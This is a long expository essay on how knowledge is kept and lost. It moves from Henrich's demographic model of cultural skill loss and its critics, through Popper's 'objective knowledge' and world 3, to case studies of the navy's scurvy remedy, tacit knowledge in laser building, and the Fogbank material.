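Vaesen and colleagues' more general objection is that people don't learn the way Henrich assumed. In his model, everyone copies the most skilled person in the population. He defended this assumption as cautious, since learners who picked worse teachers would lose skill even faster, but it also makes population size matter. Vaesen had already questioned it in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012). In his simulations, size made no difference when learners copied whatever most people did, and it mattered only within a certain range when they copied at random. New simulations for the 2016 article also found no effect when children learned only from a parent. The article cites several field studies of small societies in which parents appear to be the main teachers.

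Henrich had considered parents. If learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents the rest of the time, his equation becomes

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

A small p makes gains and losses slower, but the threshold in the example stays at 616. This result assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, because the change in skill is zero when p is zero. If they fell as far short of their parents as of an expert, the threshold would be e^((α/β − 0.577)/p). If people learned half the time from each, it would rise from 616 to about 379,000. A child who watches a parent for years probably loses much less than that. Still, the threshold could be far from Henrich's figure, and his claim that learning from parents leaves it unchanged is too strong.

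Henrich and colleagues respond to the fieldwork by proposing that people learn in two stages. Children learn the basics from their parents, then learn from someone more skilled if they find one. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent of the same sex, but the same study reports that young Aka men learn hunting from great elephant hunters and healing from respected shamans. Robert Aunger's work on food taboos in the Congo Basin suggests why interviews can mislead. People said they had learned the taboos from their parents, but when Aunger compared the taboos adults observed, he found that they had changed them after the age of about 20 under the influence of people outside the family.

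This is good evidence that p is above zero in many societies, at least for skills in which experts differ a lot from everyone else, but nobody can measure p for people who lived in Tasmania 5,000 years ago.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a drop in skill would lead people to abandon a technique. Suppose a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets loses some members to disease, and the survivors catch only 90. They may carry on with nets because they have fewer people to feed, or they may practise more. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools don't get worse so gradually. People who forget how to make a bowstring have no working bow, and so no reason to teach anyone how to make arrows.

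### Counting tools

If Henrich is right, larger populations should generally have more complicated tools. Islands are a good place to test this because the sea limits how much people can borrow from their neighbours. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten Pacific island groups at about the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a baited crab trap with a lever had 16.

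Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Among the exceptions, the 8,000 Trobriand Islanders had 19 kinds, fewer than half as many as the people of Yap, who numbered under 5,000. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just ten cases and one population is more than fifteen times the size of the next largest. The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), denied that these data support the model at all.

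Other comparisons have given mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues looked for studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and found eight. Only this one and Kline and Boyd's supported population size. In four of the others, only environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail, was associated with more complex tools. They also warned that large societies tend to have specialists, who can master harder crafts because they practise little else. Neither of the two supportive studies had allowed for this.

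Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies relied on much the same data, and that all of them mismeasured population size. In the model, N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be far larger than the number living in one community. Collard's work on hunter-gatherers in western North America treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and met for yearly rituals. Some of the Californian groups in the same data used shell money to trade with one another.

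The headcounts were also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared the numbers Collard had used for 15 Californian peoples with those in an older survey and found that they matched for only one. One group of Yokuts had 360 members according to one source and 3,900 according to the other.

These faults are serious, and such poor numbers could easily hide a real effect. But the defence also makes the theory harder to test. If researchers assume that any small group with elaborate tools had neighbours to learn from, and that any large group with simple tools was poorly connected, no population figure could count against the theory. For a fair test, they need to choose a measure of contact before they look at the tools. Kline and Boyd went some way towards this by rating each island group's contact with others as high or low.

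### Groups in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in 2013, with 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched videos of how to draw a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, then had 15 rounds to make their own. Nets earned more but were harder to make. After each round, the students could see how well others in their group had done and watch how one of them had made his tool.

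Tools in larger groups were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve. Larger groups were also more likely to keep using both arrowheads and nets. Small groups were more likely to switch to arrowheads and never recover the ability to make nets, which resembles what Henrich thought had happened in Tasmania.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded the opposite, that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the analysis can look at individuals or at groups, and that the right choice depends on the question. For example, suppose every player has a 20% chance of still being able to make a good net at the end, whatever the size of the group. The average player is then no better in a larger group, but the chance that at least one player keeps the skill rises from 36% in a group of two to 97% in a group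 of sixteen.

A larger population is more likely to include someone exceptionally skilled. This advantage requires no cooperation, and by Wimsatt's test it is a mere sum. Organisation becomes important when the next generation has to find that person and learn from them.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, studied that step in two experiments published in 2014. Participants formed ten successive generations and could learn from either one or five members of the generation before. In one experiment, beginners used image-editing software to reproduce a picture. Skill improved over the generations among those with five teachers but not among those with one. The other experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster among those with one teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five possible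 teachers was better than everyone with one.

An earlier experiment by other researchers found no effect of group size. Henrich and colleagues suggest that its task was too easy, which would fit the model, since small groups can maintain easy skills in it. Overall, the experiments support the claim that people with more teachers to choose from can keep harder skills. They don't show how large the effect is over thousands of years, when a learner can practise for a decade and a community can decide that a craft is worth the effort.

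### The collective brain

In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) calls a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain". He argues that large, well-connected populations improve their techniques faster and can maintain more complex ones. As an example of people separated from such a population, he describes an American expedition of 1854. Isaac Strain led 27 men into the forests of Darién in Panama, ignoring the advice of the Cuna who lived there. When their fishhook broke they couldn't make another, and they poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides found the rest. The men were experienced and highly motivated, but none of them had learned how to live in that forest.

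Connections can give learners a better choice of teachers, and they can also help people create new techniques. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) describes a mathematical model in which separate populations develop their own techniques and migrants then bring these techniques together, so that people can combine them into new ones. A population that has always been in close contact may have fewer different techniques to combine, so more contact is not necessarily better, as Hutchins also found in his simulated communities.

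Henrich and colleagues see the same effects outside toolmaking. A study of Polynesian languages found that larger populations gained words faster and smaller ones lost them faster. Larger cities also produce more patents and inventors, but they attract people who are already inventive and have more universities and investors, so they are a poor test of whether population size alone matters.

Specialists still give opposite impressions of how well supported the theory is. *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 article on the evolution of human behaviour, describes growing support for the view that environmental risk predicts hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. It also cites a count by Collard's group in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support an effect of population size. By contrast, Derex's encyclopaedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, from March 2026, presents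 population size as a key influence and Tasmania as a well-known example of loss, and does not mention either among the field's open controversies. Derex co-wrote the 2016 reply to Vaesen, so the entry is not a neutral assessment.

A population's size and connections can probably limit which skills it keeps, while risk, climate and specialisation probably also affect which ones it needs. How much each factor mattered in any particular prehistoric society is still unknown.

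In Henrich's model of a single skill, the best fishhook maker knows everything the population knows about fishhooks, although the word "brain" may suggest that the population knows something none of its members does. Whether the next generation will have someone equally good depends on the population.

Whether a skill survives also depends on who can meet whom. With an α of 7 and a β of 1, the average skill of 1,000 learners in regular contact rises by 0.48 a generation. If a flooded valley divides them into two groups of 500 that never meet, the average in each group falls by 0.21 a generation, even though the people are just as clever and every expert is still alive to teach. The skill had outlasted many generations of experts because enough people could learn from each one.

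The anthropologist Adrian Bell tried to estimate α and β among women in Tonga who were learning a difficult style of weaving. Henrich and colleagues report his conclusion that the weavers could plausibly lose skill if their instructors weren't good enough. The technique had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, but Tongans had already lost it once, after European contact. People could begin reconstructing it only because an old, tattered specimen had survived in a museum.

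## Popper's libraries and knowledge without a knower

The Tongans could begin to recover their lost style of weaving because a museum had kept one old piece. Karl Popper, a Viennese philosopher of science who taught in London, imagined a whole civilisation recovering in much the same way. He described two versions of a disaster in a 1967 lecture called *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*.

Karl Popper imagined two versions of a disaster in which people lose all their machines and tools and forget everything they have learned, including how to make and use them. In the first, the libraries survive, and so does people's ability to learn from them. Barrero Salinas (2023), in *What Are Karl Popper’s Three Worlds?*, reports Popper's conclusion that the survivors could rebuild their civilisation. In the second, the libraries disappear too, which makes the ability to learn from books useless.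 Popper expected that civilisation would then take many thousands of years to return. This seems a reasonable guess, since people took about five thousand years to get from the first writing to the steam engine.

The survivors have the same abilities in both versions and remember equally little, so only the libraries can explain why one group recovers so much sooner. Popper inferred that libraries contain knowledge that exists whether or not anyone knows it. He called this objective knowledge, or knowledge without a knowing subject. If he was right, knowledge can outlast all minds together, not just each individual mind.

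### Three worlds

In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) divides everything that exists into three parts. World 1 is physical and includes stones, stars, animals and X-rays. World 2 is mental and includes pains, decisions and dreams. World 3 consists of the products of the human mind, such as languages, myths, symphonies, scientific theories and aeroplanes.

The same thing can belong to two worlds. Michelangelo's *Dying Slave* is a block of marble and also a work of art. Popper's volume of Shakespeare was a physical object, but *Hamlet* is not that volume or any other, because it would still exist if any one copy burned. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony has a manuscript, printed scores, performances, recordings and traces in musicians' brains. Popper called these its embodiments and held that the symphony is distinct from them all. He thought world 3 was very nearly what anthropologists call culture,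 but complained that they tend not to separate the contents from the objects that carry them.

Theories, problems and arguments make up the part of world 3 that matters most for knowledge. Popper defined subjective knowledge as "a state of mind or of consciousness or a disposition to behave or react" (quoted by Irzik in *Popper's epistemology and world three*). Objective knowledge is the content of what people think or write, which Popper described as what a translator tries to preserve. For example, each time Leonardo da Vinci thought that someone could build a machine that flies like a bird, he had a different mental experience, but the content of the thought was the same.

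Only contents can contradict one another. If one person expects rain tomorrow and another expects sunshine, both expectations can exist at once, but their contents cannot both be true.

Popper's "objective knowledge" is closest to recorded content, whether true or false, and is quite different from true belief held for good reasons. He puts both Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation in world 3, although they contradict each other and so at least one of them is false. The mistaken note about salt in the village bakery's notebook belongs there too.

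In *Objective Knowledge*, Popper (1966) compares theories to honey. Bees make it, store it and eat it, and a bee usually eats some that other bees made. But people also criticise the theories they consume, and often replace them. Popper summed up this process as

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

where a problem leads to a tentative theory, then to attempts to eliminate its errors, and then to a new problem. One of his favourite examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, fits this pattern well. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each proposed that an unknown planet was pulling it off course and calculated where the planet should be, and Johann Galle then found Neptune. Mercury also turned out to stray from its predicted path, but this time astronomers looked for an unknown planet and there was none.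 Newton had died more than fifty years before anyone discovered Uranus, but his theory already had consequences for how such a planet would move.

### Consequences nobody had thought of

Popper's main argument that a theory is more than anyone's thoughts uses an example from 1905. Einstein published the special theory of relativity that year, and later in the year he deduced the result now written as E = mc² in a second paper. In the months between, the formula already followed from the theory, although Einstein had not yet deduced it. Popper added that the theory may have important consequences that nobody will ever think of. He suggested that the content of a theory is the infinite set of its logical consequences.

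This is convincing as an argument about content, because what follows from a theory doesn't depend on who has noticed it. But it is odd to call everything that follows from a theory knowledge. The rules of arithmetic determine the product of any two twenty-digit numbers, but if no one has ever multiplied a particular pair, most people would say that nobody knows the answer. Rahman, Redmond and Clerbout, in *Objective Knowledge and the not Dispensability of Epistemic Subjects*, point out that Popper's objective knowledge may be inaccessible to everyone. They contrast this with the view of the logician Gottlob Frege, from whom Popper took part of the idea. Frege thought that truth is independent of knowers, but that knowledge needs somebody to grasp the truth.

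Popper's definition of content also has an awkward result for libraries. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Newton's and Einstein's theories contradict each other, so if someone combined all the books in a library that held both, the resulting theory would imply every statement, true or false. What follows from a library's contents therefore depends on which books a reader takes together.

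Published findings can be valuable in combination. In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical articles that rarely cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that blood is often too viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers and toes. Swanson put together this published evidence, which no one had connected before, and proposed that fish oil might help people with the syndrome.

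### Numbers and their problems

Popper made a similar argument about the natural numbers. People invented counting, with a rule that always gives the next number. They then discovered that some numbers are prime, meaning divisible only by themselves and 1. People did not intend to create primes and cannot get rid of them.

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 together and adding 1, for example, gives 30,031, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the six. Its prime factors, 59 and 509, are therefore not on the list. The same method shows that any finite list of primes is incomplete. There are also much harder problems about the primes, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how they are distributed.

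Popper thought the natural numbers were an especially hard example for materialists, because an infinite sequence can't have a complete physical copy. But a materialist can reply that the rule for producing the sequence is short enough for a child to remember, and that the primes follow from the rule. The example does show that people can make something and then discover facts about it that they didn't intend and can't change. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper calls this the partial autonomy of world 3.

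### How a theory changes the world

Popper's other argument starts from what people mean by "real". A baby probably learns the idea from things it can hold, drop and put in its mouth. Physicists extend it to X-rays and magnetic fields because these affect ordinary objects. Popper therefore proposed that anything is real if it can affect physical things, directly or indirectly. He argued that theories meet this test because people have changed the world far more with theories than with screwdrivers or scissors. His examples include the atom bomb, which depended on special relativity, and television, which depended on the theory of electromagnetic waves.

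But he conceded that, as far as he knew, theories have these effects only indirectly, and must first be "grasped or understood by a mind". Before relativity could contribute to the bomb, physicists had to take an interest in it and work out and understand its consequences. Popper considered whether computers were an exception, since they can also work out what follows from a theory, but answered that they can do so only because people have built and programmed them. Satellite navigation systems now correct their clocks for relativity without anyone having to think about it, but on Popper's view this still required a mind, because engineers who understood the theory had to design the system.

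The concession matters for the thought experiments. A surviving library does nothing to rebuild a civilisation until someone reads it.

### Is there anything besides the copies?

Materialists, as Popper described them, think that only physical things exist. In their view, there is no Beethoven's Fifth beyond its scores, its recordings and the traces of it in people's brains. In the same way, what helps the survivors is paper and ink. Dualists add people's experiences and thoughts, but agree that nothing else is needed.

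Popper replied that a book changes the world because it carries a message, and that its other physical features don't matter. A variation on his thought experiment supports him. Suppose the libraries survive, but with the letters in every book shuffled. The survivors have as much paper and ink as before, but are no better off than if the libraries had burned. Now suppose every book is replaced by a good translation into another language the survivors can read. Nearly every page looks different, but they recover just as well. Recovery therefore depends on something that shuffling destroys and translation preserves, which is what Popper meant by content.

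A careful materialist can accept this. The order of the letters is as physical as the ink, and so are the brains that respond to two different texts in the same way. Kim's objection to strong emergence applies here too. If marks and brains are enough to explain every step from a physics paper to a power station, the content has no separate effect. Popper denied that they are enough. He held that minds, and through them theories, influence the physical world from outside it. As evidence, he pointed out that human brains have probably changed little in a century, while our surroundings have changed beyond recognition. This is weak evidence, because what people have learned has changed a great deal, and a materialist thinks learning changes the brain.

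Popper had a better reply to people who want to drop contents for the sake of simplicity. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked why anyone should add mental states to bodily states, which "exist anyway". Popper answered that people could have dismissed chemistry the same way, by declaring that every chemical state was really a physical state, and would then have learned nothing about how the two are related. He was defending mental states, but the same reasoning applies to contents. Nobody has a purely physical description of what all statements of E = mc² have in common, across every language and medium. So it makes sense to keep talking about contents, even if they don't form a separate world.

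Popper was much less willing to believe that groups exist over and above individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a society is no more than the sum of its members. This is consistent with his belief in world 3 because he located knowledge in what people have produced, not in a group mind. Few other individualists about society would want to believe in world 3, but they could do so for the same reason.

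### How something timeless can have a history

Another objection is that Popper makes world 3 both timeless and man-made. The theorem that there is no largest prime was true before anyone could count, and it will still be true when nobody is left. If world 3 consists of such truths, people can only discover what was always there, and world 3 cannot grow.

Popper answered that truth and logical relations are timeless, but the theories that have them are not. When a carpenter makes a square frame, the frame is new, even though the diagonal of a square has always been √2 times its side. Popper rejected the view that theories have always existed, because it makes it very hard to explain how people and theories could affect each other. He preferred to compare theories to birds' nests, which are made by living things and have a history.

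This is a good answer for theories that someone has formulated, and it can also cover their unnoticed consequences, which entered world 3 as unintended by-products. But in the lecture that introduced the thought experiments, in a passage quoted by Rahman and colleagues, Popper also included in world 3 theories that have "never been produced or understood". A theory can hardly be a human product if nobody has produced it and it doesn't follow from a theory that somebody has produced. Popper could have avoided this difficulty by leaving such theories out. His thought experiments don't need them, since libraries contain only what someone has recorded and what follows from it.

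### The readers Popper left alive

The most damaging objection is that Popper's two cases change only the libraries. A full comparison would also change the survivors' ability to learn from books.

| | People can learn from books | Nobody can learn from books |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries survive | Civilisation recovers | No recovery until someone learns to read them |
| Libraries disappear | No recovery for many thousands of years | No recovery for many thousands of years |

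Popper placed the knowledge in the libraries because, if people can read, recovery depends on whether the libraries survive. The same reasoning would also place it in the readers, since surviving libraries help only if people can read them. It is safer to conclude that recovery depends on both.

The ability to learn from books is also hard to separate from other knowledge. Someone who has forgotten everything about ovens, flour and heat will not get much from a recipe, even if she can pronounce the words. Picture books, dictionaries and school primers can help readers work up to harder books, but readers need some language and some knowledge of the world to begin. Popper did not say how much of this his survivors keep. Scientific American's *Doomsday* (2008) adds that science, medicine and engineering depend on skills that people hand down in person and that books cannot replace. If so, even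 good readers with complete libraries may recover slowly.

According to Barrero Salinas, the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass argues that a library contains only potential knowledge, in the form of marks that can produce knowledge when someone reads them. Elder-Vass also holds that a book has no definite content, because readers in different circumstances may interpret it differently.

Popper acknowledged that maps and plans are "valueless for those who cannot read them". But he insisted that a reader can misunderstand a theory and that someone else can correct the mistake. In *Unended Quest* he says that this has happened even to the originators of theories, including Einstein. Such corrections would be hard to make sense of if a theory's content were whatever each reader took it to be. This argument is strong for a multiplication table, which leaves very little room for interpretation, but weaker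 for a poem or a constitution, where well-informed readers may never agree.

Rahman and colleagues suggest a way to treat knowledge as objective without leaving people out. Popper thought that knowledge grows through criticism, but criticism requires people to challenge one another's claims. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat an argument as a game with fixed rules, in which a Proponent defends a thesis and an Opponent attacks it. A Proponent may win one game because the Opponent missed a good move, but the argument is sound only if there is a strategy that would let any Proponent win, whatever the Opponent does. Soundness then doesn't depend on any particular player, although the game still needs players. In this sense, knowledge can be independent of any particular mind while still depending on there being minds.

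### A book that nobody reads

Popper thought that a book contains knowledge as long as someone could read it, even if nobody does. In the 1967 lecture he imagined a computer that prints tables of logarithms which nobody ever consults. He held that the tables still contain objective knowledge. After humanity dies out, some other civilised species might find them and work out what they mean.

Whether this is knowledge depends on the sense of the word. The content recorded in the unread tables is accurate, but nobody believes that the logarithm of 2 is about 0.3010 because of them, or has gained any skill or understanding from them. Popper was not much concerned about the word, and the question is partly one of usage. But people who say that humanity knows something usually mean that somebody could act on it without first rediscovering how to read it. In that ordinary sense, the tables on an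 empty planet are a means of gaining knowledge, and their usefulness depends on who finds them. Even human readers may need other evidence to decipher human writing, as the long effort to read Linear B showed.

The case for collective knowledge is much stronger for a civilisation with readers. Someone who read a book a day for seventy years would finish about 25,600, while a national library has millions. No one knows most of what the civilisation's libraries contain, but almost any of it may be available to someone who has the training and knows where to look. The books also remain as one generation of readers replaces another.

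Popper also claimed that a book can keep its place in world 3 even when no copy exists. In *Unended Quest* he mentions the influence of lost books and people's search for them. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, of which only seven survive complete. Scholars look for the others, which they know about from surviving ancient lists, quotations and scraps of papyrus. By Popper's test, something is real if it can affect physical things, but a play can have no new effects once every copy, quotation and memory of it has gone. His second thought experiment depends on this, because if the contents of the libraries could still help people after every book was lost, the survivors without libraries would recover as quickly as those with them.

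## When the records survive and the knowledge does not

Popper imagined survivors who could read a complete library but had forgotten everything else. People can also lose knowledge in much less extreme circumstances while its records survive. In the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy lost an effective way of preventing scurvy, although the evidence was in print. Its doctors no longer knew why their predecessors had chosen lemons. In the twentieth century, physicists who had read the published descriptions of a new laser could not make one work. The US government later struggled to produce a material it had made in the 1980s. In both cases, people knew what they wanted to make but lacked the skill to make it.

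### Twelve sailors with scurvy

Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C. The gums swell, old wounds reopen, and patients who get no fresh food eventually die. Sailors, who lived for months on biscuit and salted meat, were especially at risk. Some of them knew a remedy long before anyone tested it. Vasco da Gama's crew bought oranges off East Africa in April 1498, and all the sick had recovered six days later, according to a record of the voyage quoted in *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases*. The German medical review *Scurvy* reports that in 1735 the army doctor Johann Kramer advised ships with scurvy on board to head for Portugal and treat the men with orange juice.

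In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, chose twelve sailors at a similar, early stage of scurvy and divided them into six pairs. Each pair received a different traditional remedy, according to an EBSCO reference article. After six days, the two men who ate two oranges and a lemon a day had clearly improved. The two who drank cider were slightly better, and the other eight had not improved.

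Only two of the twelve men ate citrus fruit, but their recovery is stronger evidence than such a small group would suggest. If two of the men had been about to recover whatever they took, the chance that they were the two given citrus was only one in 66, because twelve men can form 66 different pairs. Vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid both failed, so Lind also had evidence that sourness alone was no use.

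Lind published the trial in 1753, but the navy did not introduce citrus rations until 1795. The James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical trials, gives several reasons. The authorities were receiving a flood of suggestions about scurvy, and lemon juice was an old one. Lind gave no reason for his choice of remedies. He also recommended vegetables that probably would not have helped, and a syrup called a "rob", which he made by heating the juice. Heating destroys much of the vitamin C. A reader of Lind's book in 1760 would have found the right remedy among several wrong ones, with no theory to tell them apart.

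Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and ‘Dead Men’s Cloaths’*, compared Lind's account with the navy's papers for the Salisbury. Lind began his trial after eight weeks at sea, but the muster roll lists almost nobody as sick until the ship returned to Plymouth in June. Sutton suspects that officials discouraged captains from reporting sickness, and that this may have contributed to the neglect of Lind's work.

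### From lemons to limes

The juice worked very well once the navy issued it. Haslar, the naval hospital near Portsmouth, admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two between 1806 and 1810. By 1816 the navy had far better evidence than Lind's trial on twelve men. In *On Scurvy*, published that year, Thomas Trotter, who had been Physician to the Fleet during a general outbreak in the 1790s, asked naval doctors to tell him what they had learned about prevention and cure, so that a new edition could cover twenty years of war.

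The evidence showed that the juice worked but not why. Like the Tukanoan women who made manioc safe without knowing about cyanide, the navy had a technique it did not understand. Many people assumed that acid cured scurvy. The BBC's *James Lind* traces this idea to Lind himself, whereas BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* points out that he had found acids alone to be useless. BlueSci's account fits the trial better, but the acid theory lasted.

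Naval writers also used the words "lime" and "lemon" loosely. In the 1780s the naval surgeon Gillespie, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, asked for the preserved juice of "limes or lemons", as though they were a single remedy. He described a captured Dutch ship carrying more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice, which his hospital had found almost as good as fresh juice. Readers decades later could not easily tell from such reports which fruit had protected the fleet.

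In the 1860s the Admiralty switched from lemons to cheaper limes from a new British plantation in the Caribbean. Limes had only about half the vitamin C, according to the BBC, and the juice lost still more in storage and when boiled. The change would have been harmless if acidity were what mattered, because limes are just as sour.

The long voyages of Nelson's time might have exposed the mistake within a year or two. But by the 1860s, steamships were covering in weeks distances that had once taken months. Crews that reached port and fresh food before scurvy had time to develop would stay healthy with strong juice, weak juice or none, so their health seemed to confirm that the limes were working.

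### The Nares expedition and the tainted tins

The British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76, led by George Nares, tried to reach the North Pole by way of Greenland and spent a winter in the ice. Its crews went without fresh food long enough to test the lime juice properly. Neatorama's *The Lost Cure for Scurvy* (2010) quotes the writer Maciej Cegłowski's account of the sledging party. Two men developed scurvy within days of leaving the ship, and half the party were sick within five weeks. The party barely got back, even though it had left plenty of food along the route for the return. A rescue party found that lime juice no longer had its usual dramatic effect.

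An official inquiry blamed Nares for sending out the sledges without lime juice. The navy's history made this a natural conclusion, but the men had been drinking lime juice on the ship all winter.

Doctors who compared the old records with the new ones thought the same juice had rid Nelson's fleet of scurvy but failed Nares. Instead of asking whether the juice had changed, many decided that it had never been very important and looked for another cause of the disease.

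Bacteria were the great medical discovery of the age, and according to a history of scurvy from the sailing ship Bark Europa, people came to blame scurvy on ptomaine, a bacterial waste product found particularly in tainted tinned meat. The theory was wrong, but people could use it to explain much of what polar explorers saw without considering lemons. Explorers who lived on tinned meat often developed scurvy, while those who ate fresh meat stayed well. This was actually because fresh meat contains some vitamin C, most of which the heat of canning destroys.

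The true explanation of scurvy would have sounded far-fetched. *Rediscovering the cure for scurvy* quotes Cegłowski pointing out that it required a trace substance found in fresh limes and bear kidneys, but not in a cask of lime juice, because someone had prepared the juice in a copper vessel.

Old books were not much help in choosing between theories of scurvy. A British medical journal reprinted the advice of John Woodall, a seventeenth-century ship's surgeon, as *Ancient Methods of Treatment* (1906). The reprint describes treating scurvy with enemas, bleeding and strong purges. Woodall had also praised lemon juice, but a doctor in 1906 had no obvious reason to trust one part of his advice more than another.

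In 1911, during Robert Scott's expedition to the South Pole, the naval surgeon Edward Atkinson gave his companions a lecture on scurvy. According to a fellow explorer's summary, included in Cegłowski's essay on Idle Words (2010), Atkinson favoured the theory that bacteria caused the disease by making the blood acid. The expedition had brought a sodium salt to make the blood more alkaline. Doctors, who had once recommended acid as the cure, now suspected that it was the cause. Atkinson knew that there had been little scurvy in Nelson's day, but thought the reason was unclear because "modern research" showed that lime juice only helped to prevent it. This may well have been true of the lime juice the researchers had tested.

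### What the guinea pigs changed

Two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, had already made the decisive discovery in 1907. While studying beriberi, another disease of ships' crews, they fed guinea pigs little but grain and bread. The animals developed something very like scurvy, which fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented. The choice of animal was lucky because guinea pigs, like people, have to get vitamin C from food, while rats and most other mammals make their own.

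Researchers could now test a sample of juice in weeks, without sending a crew to sea. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* lists questions that had kept the remedy in dispute for more than a century, such as why boiling or contact with copper made the juice useless and why lemons worked better than limes. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London compared the two fruits in guinea pigs and found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost worthless.

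One of the team, Alice Henderson Smith, then checked the naval records and showed that the "lime juice" of Nelson's time had mostly been lemon juice. Anyone could have checked this in 1876, but nobody had a strong reason to ask which fruit was used until the guinea pig experiments showed that it mattered.

The Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated the substance in 1928 without realising what it was, and tests on guinea pigs in 1932 identified it as vitamin C. The navy had recovered the knowledge that lemons were better than limes, and it now had an explanation that nobody had known in 1795.

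### Learning to build a laser

An accurate explanation may still leave a reader unable to do what it describes. In 1970 Harry Collins wandered around the laboratories of the University of Essex, looking for a subject for a master's thesis in sociology. He chose a group of researchers trying to copy a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports the larger study that followed. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser, in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The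 laser suited the study because success was easy to recognise.

Collins met nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried, despite a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded, apart from the inventors' own, had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. Four of the twelve links he traced involved someone moving for a long period. Twice, people told him they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

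Some of the difficulty came from secrecy, so this does not prove that nobody could have written the skill down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what a published article contains is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist said that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth.

Even those who wanted to help did not know which features of their lasers mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that it had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One researcher admitted to having four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

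Collins's evidence shows that much of the builders' skill was tacit, in the sense that they had not written it down. It does not show how much they could have written down if they had understood the device better and had no rivals. When he wrote, an American laboratory was working from a new article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. The laboratory had begun by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

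Relations between the laboratories mattered too. Among the seven laboratories, eight of the 21 possible pairs had not heard of each other's work on the laser. When Collins told them, they still made no new contacts, because they feared that rivals would take their ideas. Most of the help came from one government laboratory, which was far enough ahead to have little to lose by sharing. Collins estimated that the group with the electrode problem could have saved about six months and £2,000 by cooperating with another British laboratory.

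Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a similar pattern with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Although papers on it had been published, only people who had built one could build another elsewhere. Collins (2001) later studied a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the measurement, and Collins attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

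### Fogbank

An organisation can also lose a skill when experienced staff leave. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The programme needed a secret material code-named Fogbank, last made for earlier warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

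The NNSA recognised the danger but was confident that it could make Fogbank again because it had done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that this assumption was often false. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million, developing a substitute material took $23 million, and keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay took the other $24 million.

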